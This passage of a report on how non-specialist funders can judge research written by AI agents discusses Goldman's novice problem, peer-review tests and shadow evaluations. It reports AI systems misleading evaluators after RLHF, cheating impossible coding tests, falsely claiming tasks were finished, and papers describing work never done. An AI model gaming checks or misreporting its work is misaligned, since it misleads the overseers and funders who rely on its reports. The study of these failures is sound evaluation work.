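Interests that could bias research are easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. An agent has no salary to protect, but its developer may want impressive results, and its training may have rewarded it for pleasing whoever graded its work. Goldman worried most about biases shared by a whole field, because a novice can't detect them by checking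 whether other experts endorse the work. A bias from training poses the same problem, since every copy of the model has it.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees enough such predictions come true can recognise expertise without having it. Track records may even be easier to compile for agents than for people, since a tester can put hundreds of questions to a model and check its answers as the outcomes become known. However, developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may not have its predecessor's strengths. A good record on questions with clear answers may also be weak evidence of how well a model handles other questions. The corrections to OpenAI's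 722 manuscripts are the start of a record on proofs, but they are almost no evidence of whether the model chooses problems worth solving.

Even with human authors, a novice may need some of the expertise she lacks to use this evidence well. For instance, she would have to understand an objection to tell whether an expert really answered it.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Goldman's novice can hope that somebody else is able to judge the work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialists will also miss errors, and more often in agents' research than in human research, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. The four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute and write about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. A leading proposal is to have agents do a growing share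 of this research, including establishing whether the next model is safe. The final product would be an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

Much of their argument also applies to other research. They compare the humans in the later stages of such a programme to a funding body evaluating the work it funded. The programme officer with her mathematical manuscript is in roughly the same position.

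They first sort research tasks by how easily people can judge the results. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether the result is correct. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot define a bus. A hard-to-supervise task has no clear criteria either, and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed, so asking more people does not help.

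Bowkis and colleagues use historical examples to support the claim that research contains many hard-to-supervise tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence. Such examples show that whole fields can be wrong, but not how often. The medical-school experiment on grant proposals comes closer to supporting the argument, because the outsiders' scores leaned in one direction.

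How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who supervises it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that specialists can judge easily but non-specialists cannot, as a stand-in for tasks that nobody can judge well. The programme officer therefore already has the difficulty judging research that Bowkis and colleagues expect specialists to have later.

Crisp tasks can also contain fuzzy ones that are easy to miss. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, build situations where they might appear, interpret what the model does and decide how to present the results. A reader can check the code and still miss a poor choice at any of these steps.

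Science has made progress despite all this because later work tends to expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept that, but their main worry about alignment is that a company could rely on a mistaken safety assessment and release a dangerous model before anybody finds the mistake. Most funders can tolerate more mistakes, although a field can take years to discover that a grant went to worthless work.

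### Training that makes errors convincing

Bowkis and colleagues begin their case for treating agents differently from people with how developers train agents. If developers train an agent to produce work that people rate highly, the agent makes fewer of the errors that raters notice. The training doesn't discourage errors that raters overlook, and an error that makes the work look better may even earn a higher rating. The mistakes that remain are then mostly ones that reviewers tend not to catch.

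An earlier experiment supports this reasoning. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that the second gives it high scores. Wen and colleagues applied this method to two small models and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could tell when the judges were wrong.

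In the reading task, a model received a long passage, a question and two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

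The team trained the reading model in two ways, one using people's judgements of answers and arguments of the same kind, and the other using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies.

| | Reading, trained on judgements of similar answers | Reading, trained on general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
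| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | Up by 18.3 points |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of them. In the first reading test, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Its faulty programs could pass every test the evaluators devised.

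Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these unintended errors.

The experiment is limited as evidence about research agents because the models, at seven billion parameters, were very small by current standards, and neither task was research. The evaluators were also short of time. More time would probably have helped, since the correct answers in the reading task came from people who had no time limit. The set-up partly explains the programming result. The team didn't have enough human ratings, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as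 well as the evaluators matched one another, but it did not require a program to be fully correct. Even so, many non-specialist evaluators also have to judge confident arguments in a hurry and without special knowledge.

Developers can also train models without human raters, on tasks that a computer can mark. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that skill at such tasks will carry over to questions of judgement, though some people expect it to. They think models write well, for example, because people can rate writing reliably enough to train models on those ratings, and no such ratings exist for hard-to-supervise tasks.

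Bowkis and colleagues' recent evidence of bad behaviour comes from coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Both models had been released by mid-2026. These figures show that capable models can produce misleading work when they cannot do a task, but the figures are weaker evidence that the errors are hard to see. The developers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could tell that any claim of success was false, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

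Human researchers also write to win approval from referees and hiring committees. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that agents' work is more strongly optimised for approval than human work. Wen's result makes that plausible, but a direct test would have to compare how often reviewers miss errors in human and agent-written research of similar quality.

### Unfamiliar errors and arguments

Reviewers learn where to look from the mistakes other people have made, and agents may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check the file name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the information could leak in ways no human reader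 would notice.

The file name is a made-up example, and this step in the argument rests mainly on the idea that agents and people think differently. Wen's programming result gives it some support, since the trained model made fewer of the errors that evaluators commonly checked for. If unfamiliar errors are common, a specialist's experience will be less of an advantage than usual. Someone outside the field who knows how language models tend to fail might catch mistakes the specialist misses.

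Bowkis and colleagues also expect that agents far more capable than people may one day give arguments that no human can follow, because the arguments depend on new concepts or on patterns learned from enormous amounts of data. The mathematician who found OpenAI's paper on his favourite problem unintelligible may have met an early case of this, or the paper may just as easily have been badly written. In mathematics, a formal proof checker can verify an argument that no reader understands, but nothing equivalent can check a conclusion about what an experiment means.

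The amount of research AI agents produce also makes it harder to judge. More papers contain more errors in total, and reviewers with a long queue may read each paper faster and rely more on the AI's output. Bowkis and colleagues base these claims on reasoning and on earlier research about people's tendency to over-trust automated systems.

### How sound papers can add up to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues also think an assessment could go badly wrong even when every paper in it is correct, if the papers' uncertainties are related. They imagine ten papers by one agent, each offering some evidence that the next model is not scheming. The ten look very reassuring if we treat them as independent. But they may all assume the same theory of how agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten lose their value.

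Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% estimate that the model is scheming. Each paper reports that the model passed a test that a safe model would pass 80% of the time and a scheming one 40% of the time. If the papers are independent, each doubles the odds that the model is safe, and after ten passes the chance of scheming is about one in a thousand. Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model passes as often as a safe one. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is then 17%. More tests of the same kind could never bring it below one in six, because none of them tests the assumption.

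This is closely related to Goldman's problem of the guru and his disciples, with papers in place of people. Bowkis and colleagues give three reasons the papers are connected: agents share training data, design and training methods; human reviewers share biases; and research projects share assumptions and techniques, as human projects also do. If agents start inventing the measures a field uses to judge success, a flaw in one measure will also affect all the work that relies on it.

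Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may be unknown. An assessor could avoid part of the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses them, she has to trust its judgement about which ones matter. The ten papers are hypothetical, and although the mathematics of this step is sound, how strongly the errors in agents' papers are connected has to be measured.

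Critics have replied that readers will simply trust all of agents' work less, because they will learn that some of it is bad without knowing which parts. On this view the main harm is wasted effort, and false confidence is less of a danger, because millions of agent-written papers might shift opinion no more than thousands of human ones would. This reasonably describes cautious readers, but discounting each paper separately is not enough. Readers need to discount the whole set for what the papers have in common. In the example above, an assessor who allows for the 20% risk in every paper, but still treats the papers as independent, would put the chance of scheming at 0.6% instead of 17%.

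Another objection, from engineering, is that some of these tasks are less fuzzy than they seem. Engineers who verify machines try to list the situations that matter, measure how many the tests have covered, and check how the machine behaved in each. This makes part of an overall judgement measurable. Somebody still has to notice when an important situation is missing from the list, and the method doesn't address correlated evidence.

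Other critics think Bowkis and colleagues are not worried enough, because better ways of combining evidence cannot help if everyone has framed the question badly. Before the financial crisis of 2008, analysts priced securities using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Their mathematics was correct, but their data contained no example of the fall that followed. An outsider may help if she asks about an assumption that people in the field have stopped noticing.

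### What the editors of one journal noticed

The management journal *Organization Science* has checked its records and found that it accepts little AI-written research, which suggests that such research is not yet good at winning approval. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed 6,957 submissions made since January 2021. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI has written, and confirmed on a sample of 230 manuscripts that the abstracts were a reasonable guide to the full papers. The figures below are for papers submitted after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A desk rejection is one that an editor makes without sending the paper to referees.

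| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise and resubmit | Readability, in standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | +0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

In these abstracts, heavy use of AI went with longer words, more jargon and more abstract nouns, which made the text harder to read, although many authors assume that AI will polish their prose. It also went with less hedging and more specific detail, which an outsider could easily take for signs of competence. Alex Murray, a co-author, told the University of Oregon that such a manuscript can look like a paper but turn out on a second reading to have no content. He credits another scholar, Joel Baum, with calling these manuscripts "research-shaped objects".

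Papers with high AI scores were still desk-rejected more often after Gartenberg and colleagues adjusted for readability, so poor prose does not explain all of the rejections. They infer that editors were noticing weaknesses in the research itself, probably without realising that AI had written the text. But when they compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Authors with weaker papers may use AI more, in which case the link reflects differences between authors more than the effect of AI on a paper.

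These results are encouraging about experienced editors, but they are only indirect evidence about research agents. Pangram detects AI writing, but not whether AI also did the analysis. A person may have written up an agent's experiment, or used a chatbot to write up her own. The editors who screened the papers were also management scholars, though not always specialists in the exact topic, and a funder from another field might have missed the weaknesses they noticed. Most importantly, rejection rates reflect only the weaknesses that editors noticed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with errors that reviewers miss, and those could be present in any paper that received an invitation to revise, including the 15 that were heavily AI-written.

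The journal's records support the worry about volume more directly. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared, and Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the increase to AI-generated writing. To cope, the journal increased its deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The journal has so far kept up by recruiting more volunteers, which a small foundation with one programme officer cannot do.

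Rejected papers can also be published elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for papers their journal had rejected and found that other journals had published 1.9% of the most heavily AI-written ones, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI writing. That is only about eight papers, and none was in a leading journal. But a reader from outside the field who came across one would know only that it had passed peer review.

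## Choosing the reviewers

Developers who want to show that a research agent works often point out that a conference accepted one of its papers. This is the cheapest outside review they can get, because the conference finds the reviewers and doesn't pay them. An evaluator with some money can instead ask specialists who had no part in the work, or researchers who have already spent months on the same question. How much the evaluator learns depends on what the reviewers know, what they get to see, and what answer they hope for.

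### Blind peer review

The best-documented case is The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and describe the test in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, with a lower bar for acceptance. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focused on interesting negative results. Its organisers and the conference's leaders had agreed to the test. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

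One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 "accept", which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because they had promised in advance to withdraw any AI-generated paper. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

The human team picked the most promising outputs at each stage, then chose three papers to submit after checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. Nobody edited the papers. Lu and colleagues point out, correctly, that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater cost. But a funder who used the system without their help would have to filter all of the papers herself. Checking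 that code does what a paper claims is also a large part of judging validity, so the workshop's reviewers saw only papers that had already passed a test many evaluators could not carry out.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and no more than one would 22% of the time. The result therefore fits papers that were about average for this workshop, or somewhat worse. The team's own researchers also reviewed the three papers and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. Their verdict deserves some weight because they had reason to want a better one.

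Conference reviewers work in the same broad field as the authors, but often not on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. A reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may not find out whether a result is correct, new and useful. Hiding the author's identity prevents reviewers from marking a paper down because a machine wrote it, or up because a famous laboratory built the machine, but it doesn't reduce the arbitrariness that the NeurIPS experiments measured.

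Reviewers also see little beyond the paper. *The more you automate, the less you see* reports a test in which Agent Laboratory, another automated research system, had to choose datasets from a list. Over 1,000 runs, more than 80% of its choices were among the first four on the list, however difficult those datasets were. A reviewer would see ordinary datasets in the paper and have no reason to suspect how the system had chosen them.

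The company Intology reported a more impressive acceptance: a paper by its system Zochi appeared in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. According to Kirgis and colleagues, however, people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the conference's reviewers. Reviewers can raise their scores after a good answer, and writing one requires judging which criticisms matter. The acceptance is good evidence of what Zochi and its developers could do together, but weaker evidence of what Zochi could do alone.

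Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors, accepted 48 of 315 submissions, or 15%. These figures include the failures, which an announcement of a single acceptance leaves out. But the submissions came from many teams using different systems and different amounts of human help, so 15% is not any one agent's success rate. Acceptance also meant doing well among other AI-written papers, which doesn't show that a paper would do well among human-written ones.

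### What a single acceptance is worth

Most announcements of an accepted paper omit the number of rejected ones, and a developer can afford many attempts. Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's creators, told Scientific American that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140.

Suppose that a poor paper has a 20% chance of acceptance at a conference and a good one has a 50% chance. These are close to the second NeurIPS committee's acceptance rates for papers that the first had rejected and accepted. If a system writes only poor papers and its developer submits *n* of them, the chance of at least one acceptance is

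1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>.

With ten papers, the weaker system has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance, and at Clune's estimate the ten would cost about $1,400. A good system would almost certainly get at least one too, so hearing about one acceptance hardly helps to tell the two systems apart.

| What the developer reports | Chance with a good system | Chance with a poor system | What it does to the odds that the system is good |
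|---|---|---|---|
| One paper submitted and accepted | 50% | 20% | Multiplies them by 2.5 |
| An acceptance, with nine other results left out | 99.9% | 89% | Multiplies them by 1.1 |
| One acceptance and nine rejections | 1% | 27% | Divides them by 27 |

The same acceptance can therefore be modest evidence for a system, almost no evidence, or strong evidence against it, depending on what happened to the other papers. The figures hold only if the ten decisions are independent. If all of a system's papers share a weakness, they will tend to be rejected together, and the true chance of a lucky acceptance will be lower than 89%, though still far above 20%.

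Hidden rejections matter less when an evaluator is judging only the accepted paper. If each paper went to only one conference, the other nine don't affect how much the reviewers' verdict on this one is worth, though she should remember that the system may produce few good papers. If the developer instead sent the same paper to ten conferences in turn, the 89% applies to that paper.

Lu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by reporting all three submissions and stating that they had tried no other venue. A funder can ask any developer for the same two facts and for the number of papers the system wrote for each one submitted.

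### Specialists with no part in the work

An evaluator who recruits her own specialists can choose people who know the subject, give them more time and decide what they see. Developers can do this too, as Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did for their medical research system in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*. They recruited ten researchers, each with more than five years' experience as a first author on AI in healthcare, to score 20 papers on a single task, classifying diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) from photographs of the retina. Their system had written five of the papers. The other 15 were by people, and the team chose five from each of three conferences, favouring highly cited papers.

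The team removed the human papers' original fonts, templates and layouts so reviewers could not tell the papers apart by appearance. Reviewers then scored each paper from 1 to 5 for novelty, coherence, clarity, the coverage of its experiments, and reproducibility. The agent's papers scored about as well as the human ones on most of these. The clearest gap was in coverage, where the agent's papers averaged 3.44, compared with 3.68 for the human papers.

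Comparing agent and human papers on the same task improves on a workshop's verdict because it shows how the same reviewers score ordinary human work. But the score sheet didn't cover whether the evidence supported the conclusions or how much the result mattered. Its "reproducibility" score covered whether the paper described its methods in enough detail, and didn't require anyone to rerun them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes designs methods too complicated for it to build, and that the code may then omit parts without any notice. A reader who had only the paper could give such work high marks for novelty and clarity.

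The blinding may also have been weaker than it looks. Researchers who have worked in an area for five years are likely to recognise some of its highly cited papers, even in a different font. Ten people read the agent's papers, but there were only five papers, all on one task. More reviewers would have given a more precise score for those five without showing whether they were typical. The developers supplied the papers, so an outside evaluator would want to know how many others the system had written.

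In *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had several AI research systems write full papers on questions from published studies in the natural sciences. Domain experts then evaluated the results against the originals, which gave them a firmer basis for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues describe the design as close to their own, except that the target papers were already public and the experts had not written them. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) summarises what is apparently the same evaluation, in which none of five systems tested on recently published papers matched the scope or depth of the original studies. It adds that the systems' results varied from run to run, missed large parts of the literature and came with overconfident conclusions.

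A specialist who has the original paper at hand does not have to rely on memory to notice that an important experiment is missing. The arrangement is practical for a funder, who can find a published paper on almost any topic. But an agent with internet access can also find the paper, or may have been trained on it, so a good result might come from looking up or recalling the answer. A bad result is easier to trust, since the agent failed even though it could have looked up the answer. The specialists may also treat the original as the only right answer and mark down a different approach that would have worked.

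An example from Gulluoglu and colleagues' own study shows the value of knowing the subject. They asked Kosmos, an agent that searches literature and analyses data, to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases would fail to respond to treatment. After about eight hours and 111 subtasks, it produced a well-illustrated and seemingly convincing report that claimed several major discoveries. The researchers found that it had missed two highly relevant datasets, which is serious in a field where a dataset may cover only tens of patients. It had also treated two other datasets as independent, although they came from the same research group and were nearly identical. Testing a prediction on almost the same data that produced it makes the prediction look more general than it is. Because the two datasets have different catalogue numbers, the test would have looked properly independent to an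 outsider checking the report.

Specialists can make the same mistake. When the team later did the analysis themselves, they tested their models by leaving out one of four groups of patients at a time, and two of the four came from the near-identical datasets. Unless they removed the overlap first, their test had a milder form of the fault they had found in the agent's.

Their second problem was to extract chemical structures from drawings in scientific papers. They read the agents' intermediate files as well as the reports, and found that the systems often succeeded by spotting a compound's name in the text and looking up its structure online, without reading the drawing. An evaluator who hires specialists can ask for such files, which conference reviewers rarely see. She can also ask for a record of what the agent expected to find. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system that ran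 psychology experiments on human participants and had to register its hypotheses before it received the data. In one study, only two of the five hypotheses received even partial support. A specialist with that record can tell that the agent did not make up its predictions afterwards to fit the results.

Specialists without a personal stake can still be biased. A developer who recruits them can choose sympathetic people, and researchers who have built their careers on a method may dislike work that bypasses it. An expert in the general area may also not know which approaches to a particular question look promising but fail, unless she has tried them.

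### Researchers who have already worked on the question

Kirgis and colleagues chose reviewers who had already worked on the questions themselves. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, gave each question to an agent and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without access to it. Since neither paper was public, the agent could not have found the answer online or learned it in training.

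Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and combined by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as medical or financial records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that would go off only when accuracy fell, and to explain why the design suited this kind of model in particular.

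The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be enough. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model, separate credit for computing, its own virtual machine and full internet access. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use tools and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They could also get reviews from three outside AI tools and from a copy of the model given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

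The team intervened three times. They fixed a software fault, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a clearer rewrite because the first versions were incomprehensible. All three helped the agents, so they cannot explain the poor results. Earlier trial runs without the model's extended reasoning had gone so badly that the team did not ask the authors to look at them.

The authors graded the papers on the same kind of form as conference reviewers use.

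| | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality, objected that the agent had picked its five main traits by hand and that its results did not hold when it tried ten. He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words. This could make the agent's control over the model look stronger than it was. He also did not see what use the method had, since by the paper's own account it worked no better than an existing alternative.

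Viet Nguyen reviewed the TabPFN paper. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example". The paper also proposed a simpler alarm, but described it in two conflicting ways. Nguyen found that under one description it was identical to an earlier method, and under the other it was a fraction of a different earlier method. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the alarm scored 0.76 on the agent's artificial data but only 0.60 on real data.

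Nguyen also wrote that the signals the agent had tried do fail, which he knew from his own experience in the field. That experience let him accept the finding but reject the sweeping conclusion the agent had drawn from it. An outside specialist could have spotted the bad inference, but would have had to trust the agent's report that the signals failed or spend weeks repeating the work.

Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and by their ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble. Africa also thought one minor result was interesting. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the *style* of such answers did not have this effect.

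### What the forecasts and the AI reviews add

Twelve of the study's collaborators, who study AI for a living, forecast the results before seeing any. They knew how the agents would work but not what the questions were. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent would produce a paper the authors would rate at least a weak accept. Individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

The forecasts make it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious, and they also show where the experts were wrong. Ten of the 12 expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did. But nine of 11 expected them to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, which did not happen. Seven of 11 expected selective reporting, but the team found from the logs that the agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence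 went the other way. A funder could collect a dozen forecasts before any evaluation with little effort.

The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human ones. For example, the AI reviewer of the personality paper also pointed out that the traits were hand-picked, and the AI reviewer of the TabPFN paper pointed out that another signal might work even though six had failed. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance. But they gave the fatal problems similar weight to the many minor ones listed with them. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data or a new idea.

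This suggests that an evaluator who cannot judge the science could use both an AI review and a specialist who has worked on the question. The AI review may give her a fairly complete list of possible faults, and the specialist can rank them and tell her which are fatal, perhaps in an hour. Neither part of this approach is proven. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Wu and colleagues had used to score their medical papers, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

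### How far to trust the authors' verdict

With only two papers, the rejections alone cannot rule out a fairly capable agent, because one that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The scores and the reasons for rejection are more informative. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and both relied on small or artificial datasets and claimed more than the evidence allowed. The team repeated the TabPFN test with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its own standard software, and saw most of the same failures. That agent found a real dataset, but spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

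Both questions also came from machine learning, where an agent can run every experiment on a computer. The results are weak evidence about biology or economics, and they cover models from mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they co-authored the study that reported the grades. One member of the core team was also an author of the TabPFN paper. Several core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, so they have a reason to welcome a rejection. The team discloses all this and has released the reviews so that others can check them. It also invites other experts to judge the agents' output, but it has held back one of the two agent papers because the human original is not yet public.

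Someone who has spent months on one answer may also undervalue a different one. Africa came close to admitting this when he complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would not put in a real review. An agent given only the question could hardly be expected to share the authors' reasons for asking it.

But the reviewers' attachment to their own methods does not explain most of what they wrote. Both said that the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, so the agents were not marked down for starting somewhere unfamiliar. Many of the problems they found would also be faults in any answer to the question, such as a measure that may be circular, a general conclusion drawn from a few failures, and two contradictory descriptions of the same method. A non-specialist reading an author's report on an agent's work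 can set aside the remarks that amount to "we did it differently" and check whether the rest would still justify the verdict.

She could also remove some of the doubt by changing the design. While the human paper is still unpublished, a third specialist could grade it and the agent's paper without knowing which is which. This would show how the original fares under the same treatment, which the existing study doesn't. Kirgis and colleagues also did not have another human team spend six days on each question, so nobody knows how well people would have done in that time. This matters less because both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. It would also help to let the agent report that it had found nothing worth publishing. The instructions required a paper, which may have led the TabPFN agent to present its failures as a discovery.

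### Matching the reviewers to the decision

A shadow evaluation tests an agent, so it cannot directly help the programme officer who already has a manuscript to assess. The closest equivalent for her is a review by a mathematician who has tried to solve the same problem. That person will know which approaches fail and why, and she will probably learn more from a few days of their time than from several reports by people in the wider field. She should ask whether they are working on a rival proof and, if the answer worries her, get a second opinion from someone who has stopped working on the problem.

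The choice changes if she is deciding whether to rely on an agent for future work.

| What she needs to decide | Whom to ask | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to look further at a system its developer is promoting | Nobody yet: ask the developer for every submission, every result and how people chose the papers | An email |
| Whether one existing paper is sound and worth building on | One or two specialists who have worked on that question, with access to the code and logs | A few days of each specialist's time |
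| Which of several systems produces better work on a topic | Outside specialists, reading a random sample of each system's papers mixed with human ones | Several specialists' time for each paper, plus someone to prepare the papers |
| Whether an agent can take over open-ended research in a field | The authors of unpublished papers in that field | About $3,000 per question for the model, plus computing and days of reviewing |

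Kirgis and colleagues had a team read the agents' logs to find out why the papers failed, a large expense that the last row leaves out. An evaluator who wants only a verdict can skip most of that reading but still needs the authors' time, which is why the study covered only two questions.

Funders have an advantage here because their grant-holders have unpublished papers. A foundation could ask five of them for one question each and run five shadow evaluations for roughly $15,000 in model costs, plus computing and the authors' time. But the grant-holders would have a new conflict of interest if they thought a good result for the agent might make them less likely to get their next grant. The foundation would have to promise not to hold such a result against them, or use authors it does not fund.

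Submitting an agent's papers to a conference takes up volunteer reviewers' time. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make things much worse for the scientific community. Lu and colleagues got permission from the conference, the workshop and a university ethics board before they submitted anything. An evaluator who cannot get that permission should pay her own reviewers, and if she can afford only one, she should choose someone who has worked on the research question.

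## Checking whether the results are valid

Someone who has spent months on the same research question is hard to find and expensive to hire, so an evaluator should check as much as she can before that person starts. Much of this checking takes little knowledge of the field if the developer provides the code, data and logs along with the paper. Logs record what an agent did, including its commands, their output and often its written reasoning. The table lists five checks, starting with the one that needs the least specialist knowledge. The programme officer could do the first herself and hire a programmer for most of the rest.

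| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each claim to a result | Invented or miscopied figures, and work the agent describes but did not do | Results that are on file but wrong |
| Rerun the code | Missing steps, and results that do not come out the same again | Mistakes that give the same wrong answer every time |
| Inspect the choice of data and the discarded runs | Easy or altered test data, and one lucky result picked from many | Choices that left no trace in the records |
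| Repeat with new seeds or new data | Luck, and methods that suit only one dataset | Flaws that the new data share with the old |
| Read the logs | Shortcuts, and the agent's reasons for its choices | Anything the agent did not write down or the reader does not recognise as a problem |

### Tracing claims to results

The evaluator lists the paper's factual claims, one per row, and looks for the file that holds each result. She compares the number, units and conditions in the file with those in the paper. If she can't find a file, she asks the developer for it. According to Inc. Russia, about 114 of 135 papers by leading AI systems on open scientific problems failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work the systems had not done. Others gave figures that contradicted the systems' own logs. An AI model made these judgements, so the exact count is uncertain, but an outsider could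 find both kinds of fault by comparing documents.

Researchers can automate much of this checking. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) used AI agents as research assistants in a study of decision-making programs in a game and a conveyor simulator. A script produced every reported number from logged files, and an automated check compared the numbers with those files. The researchers also tested each analysis script on data with known answers before using it on the real results. These precautions caught two errors. An agent had shortened the manuscript in one draft without saying so, and a statistic on how often decisions agreed had wrongly included decisions taken without ammunition. Comparing numbers with files could easily miss an error like the second on its own, because a badly defined statistic can still match its file.

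### How many claims to check

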